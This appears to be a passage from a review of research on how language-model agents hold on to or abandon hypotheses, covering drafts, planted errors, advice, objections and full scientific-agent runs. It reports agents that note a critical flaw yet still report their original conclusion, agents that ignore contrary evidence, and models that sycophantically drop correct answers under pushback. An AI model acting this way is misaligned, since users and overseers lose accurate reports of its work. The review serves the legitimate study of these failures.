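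The effect of checking the draft is less consistent. With one draft, GPT-OSS-20B lost between 27 and 38 points on the four contests. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft, it lost between 5 and 16, so much of the apparent loss from the draft came from checking it. On graduate-level science questions, however, Nvidia's Nemotron-32B scored 49% with the instruction and 39% without it.

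Both situations occur in an agent's run. When the shop agent opens a file it hasn't seen before, its situation resembles a new turn of the running sum more closely. When it rewrites invoice.py for the second time, its context includes the failed rewrite and the reasoning behind it, so contextual drag is more relevant. Unlike the models in either study, the agent also receives new test results between attempts.

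### Labelling, cleaning and retraining

Cheng and colleagues tested whether warning a model that a draft is wrong prevents the draft from lowering its score. Their prompt called the draft incorrect several times and forbade the model to copy its final answer. For Nemotron-32B, this recovered much of the loss. On AIME 2024, it scored 84% without a draft, 68% with an unlabelled draft and 77% with one labelled as wrong. GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% with the draft, whether or not it was labelled, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it on all four contests. On a set of general-knowledge questions, several models scored higher with a labelled draft than with no draft, possibly because the questions are multiple-choice and it helps to know that one option is wrong.

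Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the cases in which a model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these cases, the Nemotron models did better on the contests than they had without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse. This comparison is biased in the models' favor, since a model that recognizes an error is more likely to be able to solve that problem. GPT-OSS-20B's remaining loss is therefore stronger evidence that a wrong draft can hurt a model's performance even after the model has written that the draft is incorrect.

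Two ways of cleaning the context worked better than the label, though not reliably. In one, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem using the revision. In the other, it wrote a plan without seeing the draft, then filtered the draft, keeping only the steps that seemed correct and fitted the plan. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47% with no draft and 27% with an unchecked one. Revising the draft raised the score to 33%, and filtering raised it to 44%. On code problems, revising did better than filtering. Both methods at least double the computation and rely on the model's own judgement of which steps are correct.

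The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start again when a draft is wrong. They used 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones, in which the model checks the draft, reuses the answer if it is correct, and otherwise solves the problem without referring to the draft again. Accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only two to seven points on the other three contests, and on all four it stayed below the accuracy without a draft. The model also made less use of correct drafts. An agent trained this way might abandon the rounding hypothesis sooner, but it might also discard sound work.

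### When the error is in the files as well

All of these experiments change only text, but an agent's mistakes also change files and databases, and cleaning the history doesn't undo those changes. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model took over a half-finished task, such as filling in a weekly plan, after the previous agent had stored a wrong value. The researchers could restore the same state many times and give the model a different history each time.

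One version added a truthful note that named the wrong entry and gave the correct value. The models then got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. Another version rewrote the history so that the previous agent seemed to have stored the correct value, although the wrong one was still stored. This history contained the same correct value and no visible error, but the models got only 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. This is possibly because a model uses the history as a list of what remains to be done, and the rewritten version marks the faulty entry as finished. Most attempts reached the 24-step limit, so part of the difference may reflect work that the models had no time to complete.

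Like the running-sum results, these results show that what a model reads about past work affects how well it continues. But they also show that deleting errors from the context is a limited remedy. If someone deleted the failed rewrite from the shop agent's context, the altered code would still be in invoice.py, and the agent would no longer know why it had been changed. Deleting a failed attempt also removes what the agent learned from it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) makes this point about agents built on small models, which tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. The histories in the study by Pakhomov and colleagues came from other models, so the study can't show whether an agent treats its own mistakes differently.

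### Habits that carry over between questions

In ordinary conversation, each question differs from the last, as in the running sum, but the answers don't build on one another. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked whether behaviour still carries over. They put series of related questions to three open models and recorded whether each reply was a factual error, a refusal or a case of sycophancy, meaning a reply that bends to the user's apparent wishes. For factual errors, their measure is the sum of two probabilities:

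T = P(wrong | previous answer wrong) + P(right | previous answer right)

T is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. The amount above 1 is how much more likely a wrong answer is after a wrong answer than after a right one. T averaged about 1.12 for factual errors, so a wrong answer was about 12 percentage points more likely after a wrong answer. Refusals persisted far more, with values of 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions. For factual errors, GPT-5 scored 1.14 and 1.02 on the two quiz sets, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.10 and 1.04.

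These figures probably overstate how much a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that knows little about a subject will get several such questions wrong whatever it said before. When they shuffled the topics, the carryover largely faded, which fits either explanation. They therefore ran a more direct test on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, comparing its replies to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The same measure was only about 1.03 for factual errors on both quiz sets, and 1.17 and 1.05 for refusals.

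The "trap" in the paper's title refers to the models' internal activity. The more a behaviour persisted, the more clearly the models' internal patterns differed between its presence and absence, with a correlation of 0.78 across models and question sets. This is weak evidence on whether a wrong conclusion becomes harder to abandon, since factual errors persisted least and had the least separation. Most of the influence of past answers also came from the immediately preceding one, with answers two or three turns back adding a little.

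### Beliefs that drift with the context

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that models often change their opinions over a long session, so a growing context does not always strengthen a model's first position. They asked models for their position on a question, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, it changed in 72.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed in roughly a quarter of cases under either condition.

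Reading had smaller effects. After reading long political texts, xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The answers tended to shift toward the text's politics. When Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, the shifts neither shrank nor grew consistently. They conclude that the general slant of the text matters more than any one argument in it. *The malleable mind* (2026), an AIhub article by one of the researchers, adds that more capable models often shifted further. Grok 4 only read the text in its context, though the article describes the model as trained on it.

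The debates are stronger evidence against simple entrenchment than the reading tests, because the models had taken a side and their own arguments were in the context. In the reading tests, the model had nothing of its own to defend. But changing position on a moral dilemma is not the same as correcting an error. An agent open enough to drop a wrong hypothesis could also drop a right one after enough text that leans the other way. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed if the model had simply answered the question twice.

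### Which experiments vary length

Most of these experiments change the content of the context rather than its length, or change both together.

| Experiment | What varies | Does length vary separately from content? |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, correct history | Number of earlier turns | Yes |
| Sinha and colleagues, planted errors at turn 100 | Share of earlier answers that are wrong | No, length is fixed |
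| Sinha and colleagues, recent turns only | Number of turns the model can see | No, old errors disappear with the old text |
| Cheng and colleagues | Presence and number of wrong drafts | No, each draft adds text |
| Pakhomov and colleagues | Wording of one entry or note | No, padding evens out the length |
| Simhi and colleagues, same question | Behaviour before the question | No |
| Geng and colleagues | Rounds of persuasion, or amount of reading | No, longer sessions contain more persuasion |

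Geng and colleagues did compare sessions of different lengths. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, the models' stated positions mostly changed early, while their choices of action kept shifting. When the models read texts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens, conservative texts generally had more effect the longer they were, while progressive texts had their effect early or not at all. Longer sessions in these tests put more outside pressure on the models, whereas a long agent run may consist mostly of the agent's own words.

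Only the running-sum task with a correct history isolates the effect of run length, and that history contains no wrong conclusion for the model to defend. None of the experiments varies only how often a model restates its own hypothesis, or only how late in a run the contrary evidence arrives.

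## Experiments on whether models change an answer they have given

In most experiments with planted errors, the wrong text came from the researchers or another model. To test whether a model gives a conclusion extra weight because it reached that conclusion itself, researchers let the model choose first and then give it a reason to change its mind. Models respond quite differently depending on whether that reason is advice, a loss or an objection.

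### Hiding the first answer

Researchers can remove a model's first answer from its context and ask again, as Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The model, mainly Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, answered 2,000 questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt then gave it advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and made it agree, disagree or give no answer. The prompt displayed the model's own first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

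The two halves differ only in whether the model sees its first answer, so any difference in the final answers must come from seeing it. Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answer letters, scaled to match how often it was right. They compared its final confidence in the first answer with the value given by Bayes' rule. In the table, a positive gap means the model was more confident in its first answer than Bayes' rule justifies.

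| Adviser's answer | Hidden: answers changed | Hidden: confidence gap | Shown: answers changed | Shown: confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 85.0% | −0.30 | 39.2% | +0.09 |
| None | about 12% | 0.00 | 0% | +0.21 |
| Same | near 0% | +0.05 | 0% | +0.09 |

Overall, the model changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. These averages imply the 12% in the table. Some change is normal even without advice, because the model's output is partly random.

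The row without advice shows choice-supportive bias most clearly. The model received no new information, but being shown its own answer left it overconfident by 0.21. For an answer that starts at 0.70, Bayes' rule would give a rise of that size after a finding about four times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. In the shop example, that would be enough to offset the evidence from the log entry.

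Opposing advice also had too much influence. Suppose the model gives its first answer a probability of 0.80, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.63. When the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it to about 0.37 and reverse the choice. Advice that agreed with the model had nearly the correct effect, at 1.10 times the Bayesian amount. An adviser that is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet when such an adviser disagreed with a hidden answer, the model was more likely than not to change it if its confidence was below 0.77.

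With the first answer visible, the model still gave opposing advice about twice its proper weight. The two errors partly cancelled, so the gap in that condition was only +0.09. A model can therefore look reasonably balanced while making two large errors in opposite directions.

### Whose answer it was

The model might have copied the visible answer without looking at the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was still reading the question. This suggests that a model will usually correct an error attributed to it when the question is easy to check.

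In another version, the prompt attributed the displayed answer to a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones. This is the reverse of what probability theory implies. Another model's answer should count for more than the model's own, because it is at least partly independent evidence.

The result is also hard to explain with the self-delusion account of Ortega and colleagues, in which a model treats its own past choices as if an informed expert had made them. If that were the whole explanation, crediting the answer to someone else should not have removed the effect. Kumaran and colleagues propose a tendency towards self-consistency, which describes the pattern but doesn't explain how training would produce it.

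GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-preview and a larger Gemma 3 model also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them than when they were hidden. But these are older models, and the questions needed only a one-letter reply, so the models could work out again anything the visible answer contained. An agent's note may contain information that the agent can't work out again after compaction.

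Someone reading an agent's notes also sees only the confidence the agent states. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), this stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while its token probabilities follow the evidence and correctness more closely. So when the shop agent writes "The cause is definitely the rounding", this may show that it has settled on the hypothesis, but not that the hypothesis is probably true.

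### Interpreting neutral facts in favour of a choice

The shop agent also explained away the log entry. In a 2025 conference paper, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested something similar in 19 models. One agent chose between two candidates, each described by three good, three bad and three neutral traits, assigned at random. A second agent learned of the decision and interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable).

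All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's traits favourably or neutrally. Some of this could be reasonable, since a competent chooser's decision is evidence about the candidates. But the scores also moved further apart when the prompt said "was chosen by you" instead of "was chosen", which adds no information about either candidate. The average rose from 2.3 to 3.5 for the chosen candidate and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for the rejected one. This is closely related to self-attribution bias, in which a model rates an action as better or safer because the conversation presents it as the model's own.

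Zhuang and colleagues gave the same task to 284 people who had or were studying for a degree. Their scores averaged 2.11 for the option they had chosen and −2.17 for the other, a wider gap than many of the models showed. In a separate memory test, models matched features to options. Most were more accurate at assigning good features to the options they had chosen, even though the full descriptions were still in their context. Within a model family, larger models generally showed less of this bias.

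These results seem to conflict with the latitude experiment, where supporting advice got almost exactly the right weight. The difference may arise because a neutral trait, like many log entries, can be read either way, while an explicit answer from an adviser with a stated accuracy leaves little to interpret.

### Investing again after bad results

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. In a classic experiment, people playing business executives did this most when they were responsible for the first investment and it had gone badly. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted the task for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and ran it 6,500 times in four settings.

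In the first setting, the model invested $10 million in one of two company divisions. It then read five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two. If the chosen division had done badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average, compared with $14.41 million if it had done well. When a predecessor had made the bad investment, the model gave the division slightly more, $5.18 million. The model therefore invested less in a failing division when it had chosen that division itself, whereas people tend to invest more.

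The model showed no escalation as an adviser either. When a vice president proposed reinvesting in a division that had done badly, the model supported the plan in none of 500 cases.

The other two settings produced escalation, but both results are hard to interpret. In one, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages after a failed investment. They escalated in 99.2% of cases when they decided as equals, and in 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. But the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports the average share of the money given to one division as 0.462 in one group, 0.992 in the other and 0.487 overall, although two groups of nearly equal size should average about 0.73.

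In the last setting, o4-mini played a vice president who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The character's stock options depended on the division, and he or she also had a divorce and a child's college tuition to pay for. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. But the model had not made the original choice to back the division, and the prompt gave the character personal reasons to favour it, so this may be competent role-play. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, but the same task without the personal details would have been a better comparison.

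An earlier investment alone was therefore not enough to make the model escalate. The test was fairly easy because the accounts stated plainly which division was doing badly. The shop agent's failed tests are less clear, since they could mean that the rounding was never the cause or that the rewrite is unfinished.

### Losses that nobody comments on

Agents usually get contrary evidence from their tools. When a test fails, the agent sees the result, but no one tells it that its hypothesis is wrong. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave three models this kind of feedback in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. In each run, a model chose between two planets 250 times, and each choice won or lost 100 gold coins. In some periods one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%, and in others both won half the time. The better planet changed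 repeatedly without notice. The prompt listed every earlier choice and result, and the model had to reply with a single letter.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly always chose the same planet again after a win. After a loss, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash switched 21–24% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 4%, compared with about 50% for people. Staying after a single loss is often correct. Leaving aside the periods when both planets were equal, a player who is 90% sure of having the better planet should still be 69% sure after one loss.

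The models' behaviour after a reversal is stronger evidence of rigidity. When the changes followed a fixed order, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the formerly better planet about seven more times in a row, while people did so about three times. Seven such choices lead to five or six losses on average, yet three losses in a row should be enough to change the mind of a player who starts out 95% sure. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged almost 20 repeats, more than the 16 rounds that any one period could last, so the count must include later periods in which its old choice may have been the better one again.

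Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices, and the results suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were rigid for different reasons. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly lowered its estimate of a planet's value after a loss. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted its estimates about as much after losses as after wins, but almost always chose the planet it rated highest, even when the difference was small.

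This task showed only choices, which can lag behind beliefs, as they did in the chemistry experiments by Akke and colleagues. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) also found a gap between belief and action in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. When seven models bet on open forecasting questions, none bet on the side favoured by its own estimate more than 79% of the time.

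Pal and colleagues also tested how models' beliefs respond to plain facts. They gave a model part of a patient's record, took its probability that the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the remaining measurements. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. The models' updates also differed considerably from those Bayes' rule gives when applied to their own estimates. But the measure of this difference ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the models held on to the first estimate or overreacted to the new measurements.

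### Giving way to an objection

Models often give up an answer when someone disputes it. Pal and colleagues asked models questions on code, facts, science and mathematics, then told them their answers were incorrect without giving a reason. Changing an answer can be sensible, because a user who objects may know something the model doesn't. The researchers therefore measured whether each model kept its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44, and slightly below zero on difficult science questions. All the models kept correct answers more often than wrong ones.

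In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of an argument from the social pressure of an objection. Seven models wrote arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the questions in a fresh session. When it was right, the next prompt presented one of its own arguments as reasoning that "supports another choice", without stating anyone's opinion. The models still abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4% and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) at the top of the range. The rate was about 21% for elementary mathematics and 81% for moral disputes, which suggests that models keep correct answers more often when they can check them. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these rates may overstate how easily an agent that reasons would change its answer.

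When the prompt added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, every model changed its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. In the latitude experiment, a similar label had made the model more likely to keep its first answer. Models seem to give more weight to text labelled as their own, even when it contradicts what they have just said. An agent that reads a wrong conclusion in its own progress file could therefore abandon a correct one it has just reached.

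Whether a model accepts a conflicting answer depends partly on how that answer is presented. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared two ways of showing a model an answer that conflicted with its own. The conflicting answer appeared either as a user's reply or next to the model's own answer in a single prompt that asked which was more accurate. The models accepted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a user's reply. Casual pushback with little or no argument, such as "The answer should be C", also swayed them more than a formal critique.

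### Why models can both persist and give way

Kumaran and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction with two separate effects. Seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence, and explicit disagreement lowers it too far. Whether the model changes its answer depends on which effect is stronger. In the latitude experiment, disagreement led to a changed answer in 39.2% of cases even when the original answer was visible. They suggest that the excessive response to disagreement may come from training on human ratings, which can reward agreement with the user, but they did not test this.

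Failed tests and lost coins provide contrary evidence without explicit disagreement. A user who writes "It's the discounts, not the rounding" rejects the shop agent's hypothesis and supplies another, and the agent would probably accept it, perhaps even if the user were wrong. When a test fails, no one tells the agent that its hypothesis is wrong or suggests another. The agent has to work this out for itself, and its own notes contain a ready explanation for the failure. A model that gives way easily in conversation may therefore still keep its hypothesis when tool results contradict it. None of these experiments tests this directly by giving a model the same contrary fact once as a tool result and once as a user's objection.

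These experiments also can't establish that commitment grows with the length of a run. Most last two or three turns. The planet game is much longer, but Wang and colleagues averaged over all the reversals in a run and did not compare early ones with late ones. Their data could support that comparison, because every run contains at least 15 reversals. A rational player would learn how often the better planet changes and switch sooner late in the game, so even a constant delay would suggest that the model was failing to learn from the run.

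## Studies of complete agent runs

In a complete run, an agent chooses its own tests, and nobody tells it which results count against its hypothesis. Researchers lose some control because each agent collects different evidence, but they can see whether an agent uses the contrary evidence it finds. Most recent studies use scientific tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden cause by experiment.

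### An audit of 25,000 runs

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material. In others, the agent had to work out something hidden, such as the metal ions in a solution or the structure of a molecule. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. All three are now old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

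To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of the runs in two passes. First it labelled what the agent wrote and did as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments. Then it drew links between these items, for instance from a result to a hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for predefined patterns, such as ignored evidence, which they defined as evidence with no link to a later judgement or hypothesis.

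By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs. In 71% they never revised a hypothesis, and in 26% they revised one after evidence had refuted it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but in its final answer it named the isopropyl ester and blamed the mismatch on the simulation.

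That is very close to what the shop agent does with the log entry, but such cases were a minority. The annotator found a contradiction that the agent never resolved in 23% of Claude's runs, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The larger figures include many runs without such a contradiction. For example, an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to revise it, yet its run counts towards the 71%. Agents also ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82% of runs), where they can skip many routine outputs without harm, and least often in the tasks that called for hypotheses (60%).

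The method probably overstates how much evidence the agents ignored. The prompt told the annotator to leave out any link it was unsure of, and every missing link makes a result look unused. The annotator also read each run in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. That error would be worst in long runs. Human experts accepted 95.7% of the annotations in 25 sampled runs, but they were mainly checking existing labels and links, so their agreement is little evidence about the missing ones.

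The paper's figures for individual models are also inconsistent. In one table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of runs and GPT-4o in 21%, but the text of the same appendix gives 4% and 1%. If the table is right, the strongest of the three models revised most often.

An agent can also change its mind without writing it down. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with ordinary planning spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. A second agent followed a protocol that tied every change of belief to specific evidence, and it completed the whole cycle from hypothesis to verdict. The first agent may have revised its views too, but nobody could trace which evidence had changed them. The absence of written revisions is therefore only weak evidence that an agent's beliefs stayed fixed.

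### Longer runs by newer models

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave 100 research tasks, most of them based on recent papers, to eight combinations of model and agent software. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps. Each agent had to plan a study, carry it out, write a report and review its own report. A judging agent then checked every run's logs, code, data and report for 45 kinds of failure.

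The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a critical flaw during its review and still reported its original conclusion. For example, an agent forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems noticed that its baseline was broken. It could have fixed the baseline with a one-line change, but it didn't, and it opened its abstract with the faulty claim. In 60.8% of runs, the agent did not address contradictory evidence.

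The agents kept these conclusions despite the evidence against them, and they wrote down the flaws rather than explaining them away. Fei and colleagues point out that these systems do not require agents to revise the report after a review. An agent that treats the review as just another text to produce would behave the same way, whatever it believed about the conclusion.

Persisting with a failed method was much rarer. The judge grouped it with two other planning failures (stopping early and perfecting a detail), and together the three made up about 3% of all recorded failures. Some agents had the opposite problem and gave up on a difficulty too soon. In one task, the score was the average of six parts, and a single part at −12.1 lowered the average. The agent correctly identified that part, tried once to improve it, failed, and spent the rest of its effort on a part where it was already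 ahead. The average rose from −2.03 to −1.96.

The judging agent agreed with human experts on 92% of labels in a sample of 50 runs. Fei and colleagues are less confident in its labels for failures of self-review and planning, which leave fewer concrete traces than a report that contradicts its own code. The 82.5% figure is based on these less certain labels.

### A hidden fault with a known answer

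In both audits, nobody could calculate how much a given result should have changed the agent's view. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate what every experiment would show under every hypothesis. The agent investigates a simulated organism with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. The organism has one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that never switches off. The agent can run up to 31 experiments. In each one, it can raise, lower or block genes or switch on a signal, and then it measures the traits. All the names are invented, so knowledge of real biology doesn't help.

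The agent must submit a diagnosis, which it can't take back, before it may try to restore the healthy traits. Seven models each worked on 60 organisms, for 420 sessions in all. They were better at repair than at diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms in one medium-difficulty set but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. This is possible because an agent can compensate for a fault by making a change further down the network. The shop agent could do something similar by subtracting the overcharge in invoice.py and leaving discounts.py as it was.

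Gogleva and colleagues knew each network, so they could identify discriminating experiments, meaning those that could rule out an alternative fault. They looked for alternative faults that matched the organism's initial readings, then simulated each possible experiment under the true fault and under the alternatives. At least one discriminating experiment existed for 43 organisms. Agents chose such experiments only slightly more often than random selection would (24.1% against 19.2%), but they ran so many experiments that 91% of sessions with these organisms included at least one discriminating experiment before the diagnosis. Their accuracy in those sessions was still only 0.30. They ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first discriminating one, so they had time to reconsider.

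One session looks like a clear case of commitment. The agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from a fault in G008. The agent ran another 14 experiments and then diagnosed G008. None of the single-gene results it had seen was decisive by the researchers' threshold, though several weak results in the same direction can add up to strong evidence. The agent ran an experiment that clearly distinguished the two faults only after it had submitted its diagnosis. In that experiment, a trait measured 0.60, while the value expected from a fault in G008 was 0.79.

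The overall figures are less clear evidence of commitment than this session. A discriminating test separates the true fault from some alternative, but not necessarily from the agent's own hypothesis, so many agents may have seen a discriminating result without seeing decisive evidence against what they believed. Accuracy was also practically the same (0.31) on the 14 organisms where only the true fault matched the initial readings. Agents should have done better on these if the main obstacle had been attachment to a plausible but wrong alternative.

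Success depended more on how agents tested the faulty gene or signal. Their accuracy was 0.71 when they pushed the true cause both up and down, and 0.04 when they pushed it in only one direction. They never identified a cause they hadn't tested. Testing a gene in both directions may make its role easier to see, or agents that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly.

### Reading the same record without the earlier reasoning

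Gogleva and colleagues then tested parts of the reasoning separately. In the simplest test, a model received two candidate faults, the reading each one predicted, and the reading from the experiment. In another version, the prompt also assigned the model one of the candidates as its current hypothesis and asked whether to keep it. Six of the seven models got nearly all of the 69 items right in both versions. DeepSeek V3 dropped supported hypotheses too often, which is the opposite of entrenchment. It kept only 74% of them, and it dropped 94% of the contradicted ones.

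The models were much worse at recognizing a result that favoured neither candidate. In the version with an assigned hypothesis, they switched to the other candidate after 5 to 13 of 43 uninformative results. An agent that did this in a long run would change its conclusions too often.

In the harder tests, the models read every experiment and result from a real session up to just before the diagnosis. Depending on the test, they then had to name the fault without being given candidates, choose between two candidates, or do the same with each candidate's predictions written out for every experiment. The table compares their accuracy on these tests with their accuracy in their own live sessions on the same 43 organisms.

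| Model | Own live session | Finished record, open question | Finished record, two candidates | Finished record, two candidates with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
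| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

When the models were told what each hypothesis predicted, they could find the decisive result in a record of about 22 experiments. Without the predictions, their accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two candidates. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that models can weigh evidence and revise a hypothesis, but struggle to work out what each hypothesis predicts.

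The main rival to the commitment account is that the agent can't work out the probability of a result under each hypothesis, which it needs to update correctly by Bayes' rule. Suppose the shop agent doesn't know what total the log should show if rounding is the cause. The log entry then looks uninformative, and the agent keeps its hypothesis, as it would if a colleague had proposed it.

The best evidence for this rival explanation comes from Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 43 records, 42 were from its own live sessions, so it judged almost exactly the same evidence twice. Its context in the live sessions also included what it had written along the way, while in the replay it saw only a neutral list of experiments and results. It scored 0.58 both times. If its earlier reasoning had been the main cause of its errors, removing that reasoning should have raised the score. However, each score has a margin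 of about 0.14 either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. The replay also limited the model's answer to 1,024 tokens, which may have offset some of the benefit of removing its earlier reasoning.

Across all seven models, accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 in live sessions and from 0.37 to 0.77 on the finished records. Six of the models were reading experiments chosen by the seventh, the strongest investigator in the study, so better evidence, rather than a fresh reading, could explain all of their gains. Gogleva and colleagues repeated part of the test with records from Qwen 3.5, but they used only the versions that name two candidates, so there is no live score for comparison.

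Their explanation also leaves one result unexplained. Qwen 3.5 named the right fault in 77% of the records when the question was open but only 53% when it chose between two candidates, although narrowing the choice should have made the task easier. Something about the two-candidate question may have lowered the scores. If so, the fall from the last column of the table overstates how badly models derive predictions. Also, in the simplest tests, the prompt had assigned models the hypothesis they gave up so readily. Kumaran and colleagues found that models hold on to an answer more when the prompt presents it as their own.

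### Conclusions that the model brought with it

An agent may also resist evidence because of what it learned in training. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this by editing the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They ran the same agents on every version, using recent models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6.

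On the original data, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time. With no data, they were right 83% of the time, so they could answer most of the questions from memory or by elimination. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. One agent, asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, found that PECAM1 was missing from the dataset but chose it anyway as "the only option left". This happened partly because the agents had to pick an answer. Offering them "the provided data are insufficient" as an option more than halved the credit for answers without evidence.

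The reversed data are a better test, because they support a definite answer. The Claude agents followed them in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Keeping the original answer can be rational when a dataset contradicts a well-established fact about human cells, because a mix-up in the labels may be more likely than a discovery. But most of the agents that kept it never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed the data only slightly more often (67%) when the reversed result looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of two cell types.

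Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about particular genes. Accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the original data hardly changed. The agents now followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% when they could see the names. They had already been able to analyse the data, but their knowledge of the genes had sometimes outweighed what they found.

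Each run in this study started afresh, so the agents had no earlier answer of their own to defend, and their persistence came from the model's training. This makes any long run harder to interpret, because a hypothesis that an agent keeps against the evidence may be one the model would favour even in a fresh run. For example, rounding errors are a familiar cause of wrong bills, so a new copy of the model that had never seen the shop agent's notes might also suspect invoice.py, in which case deleting the notes would change little.

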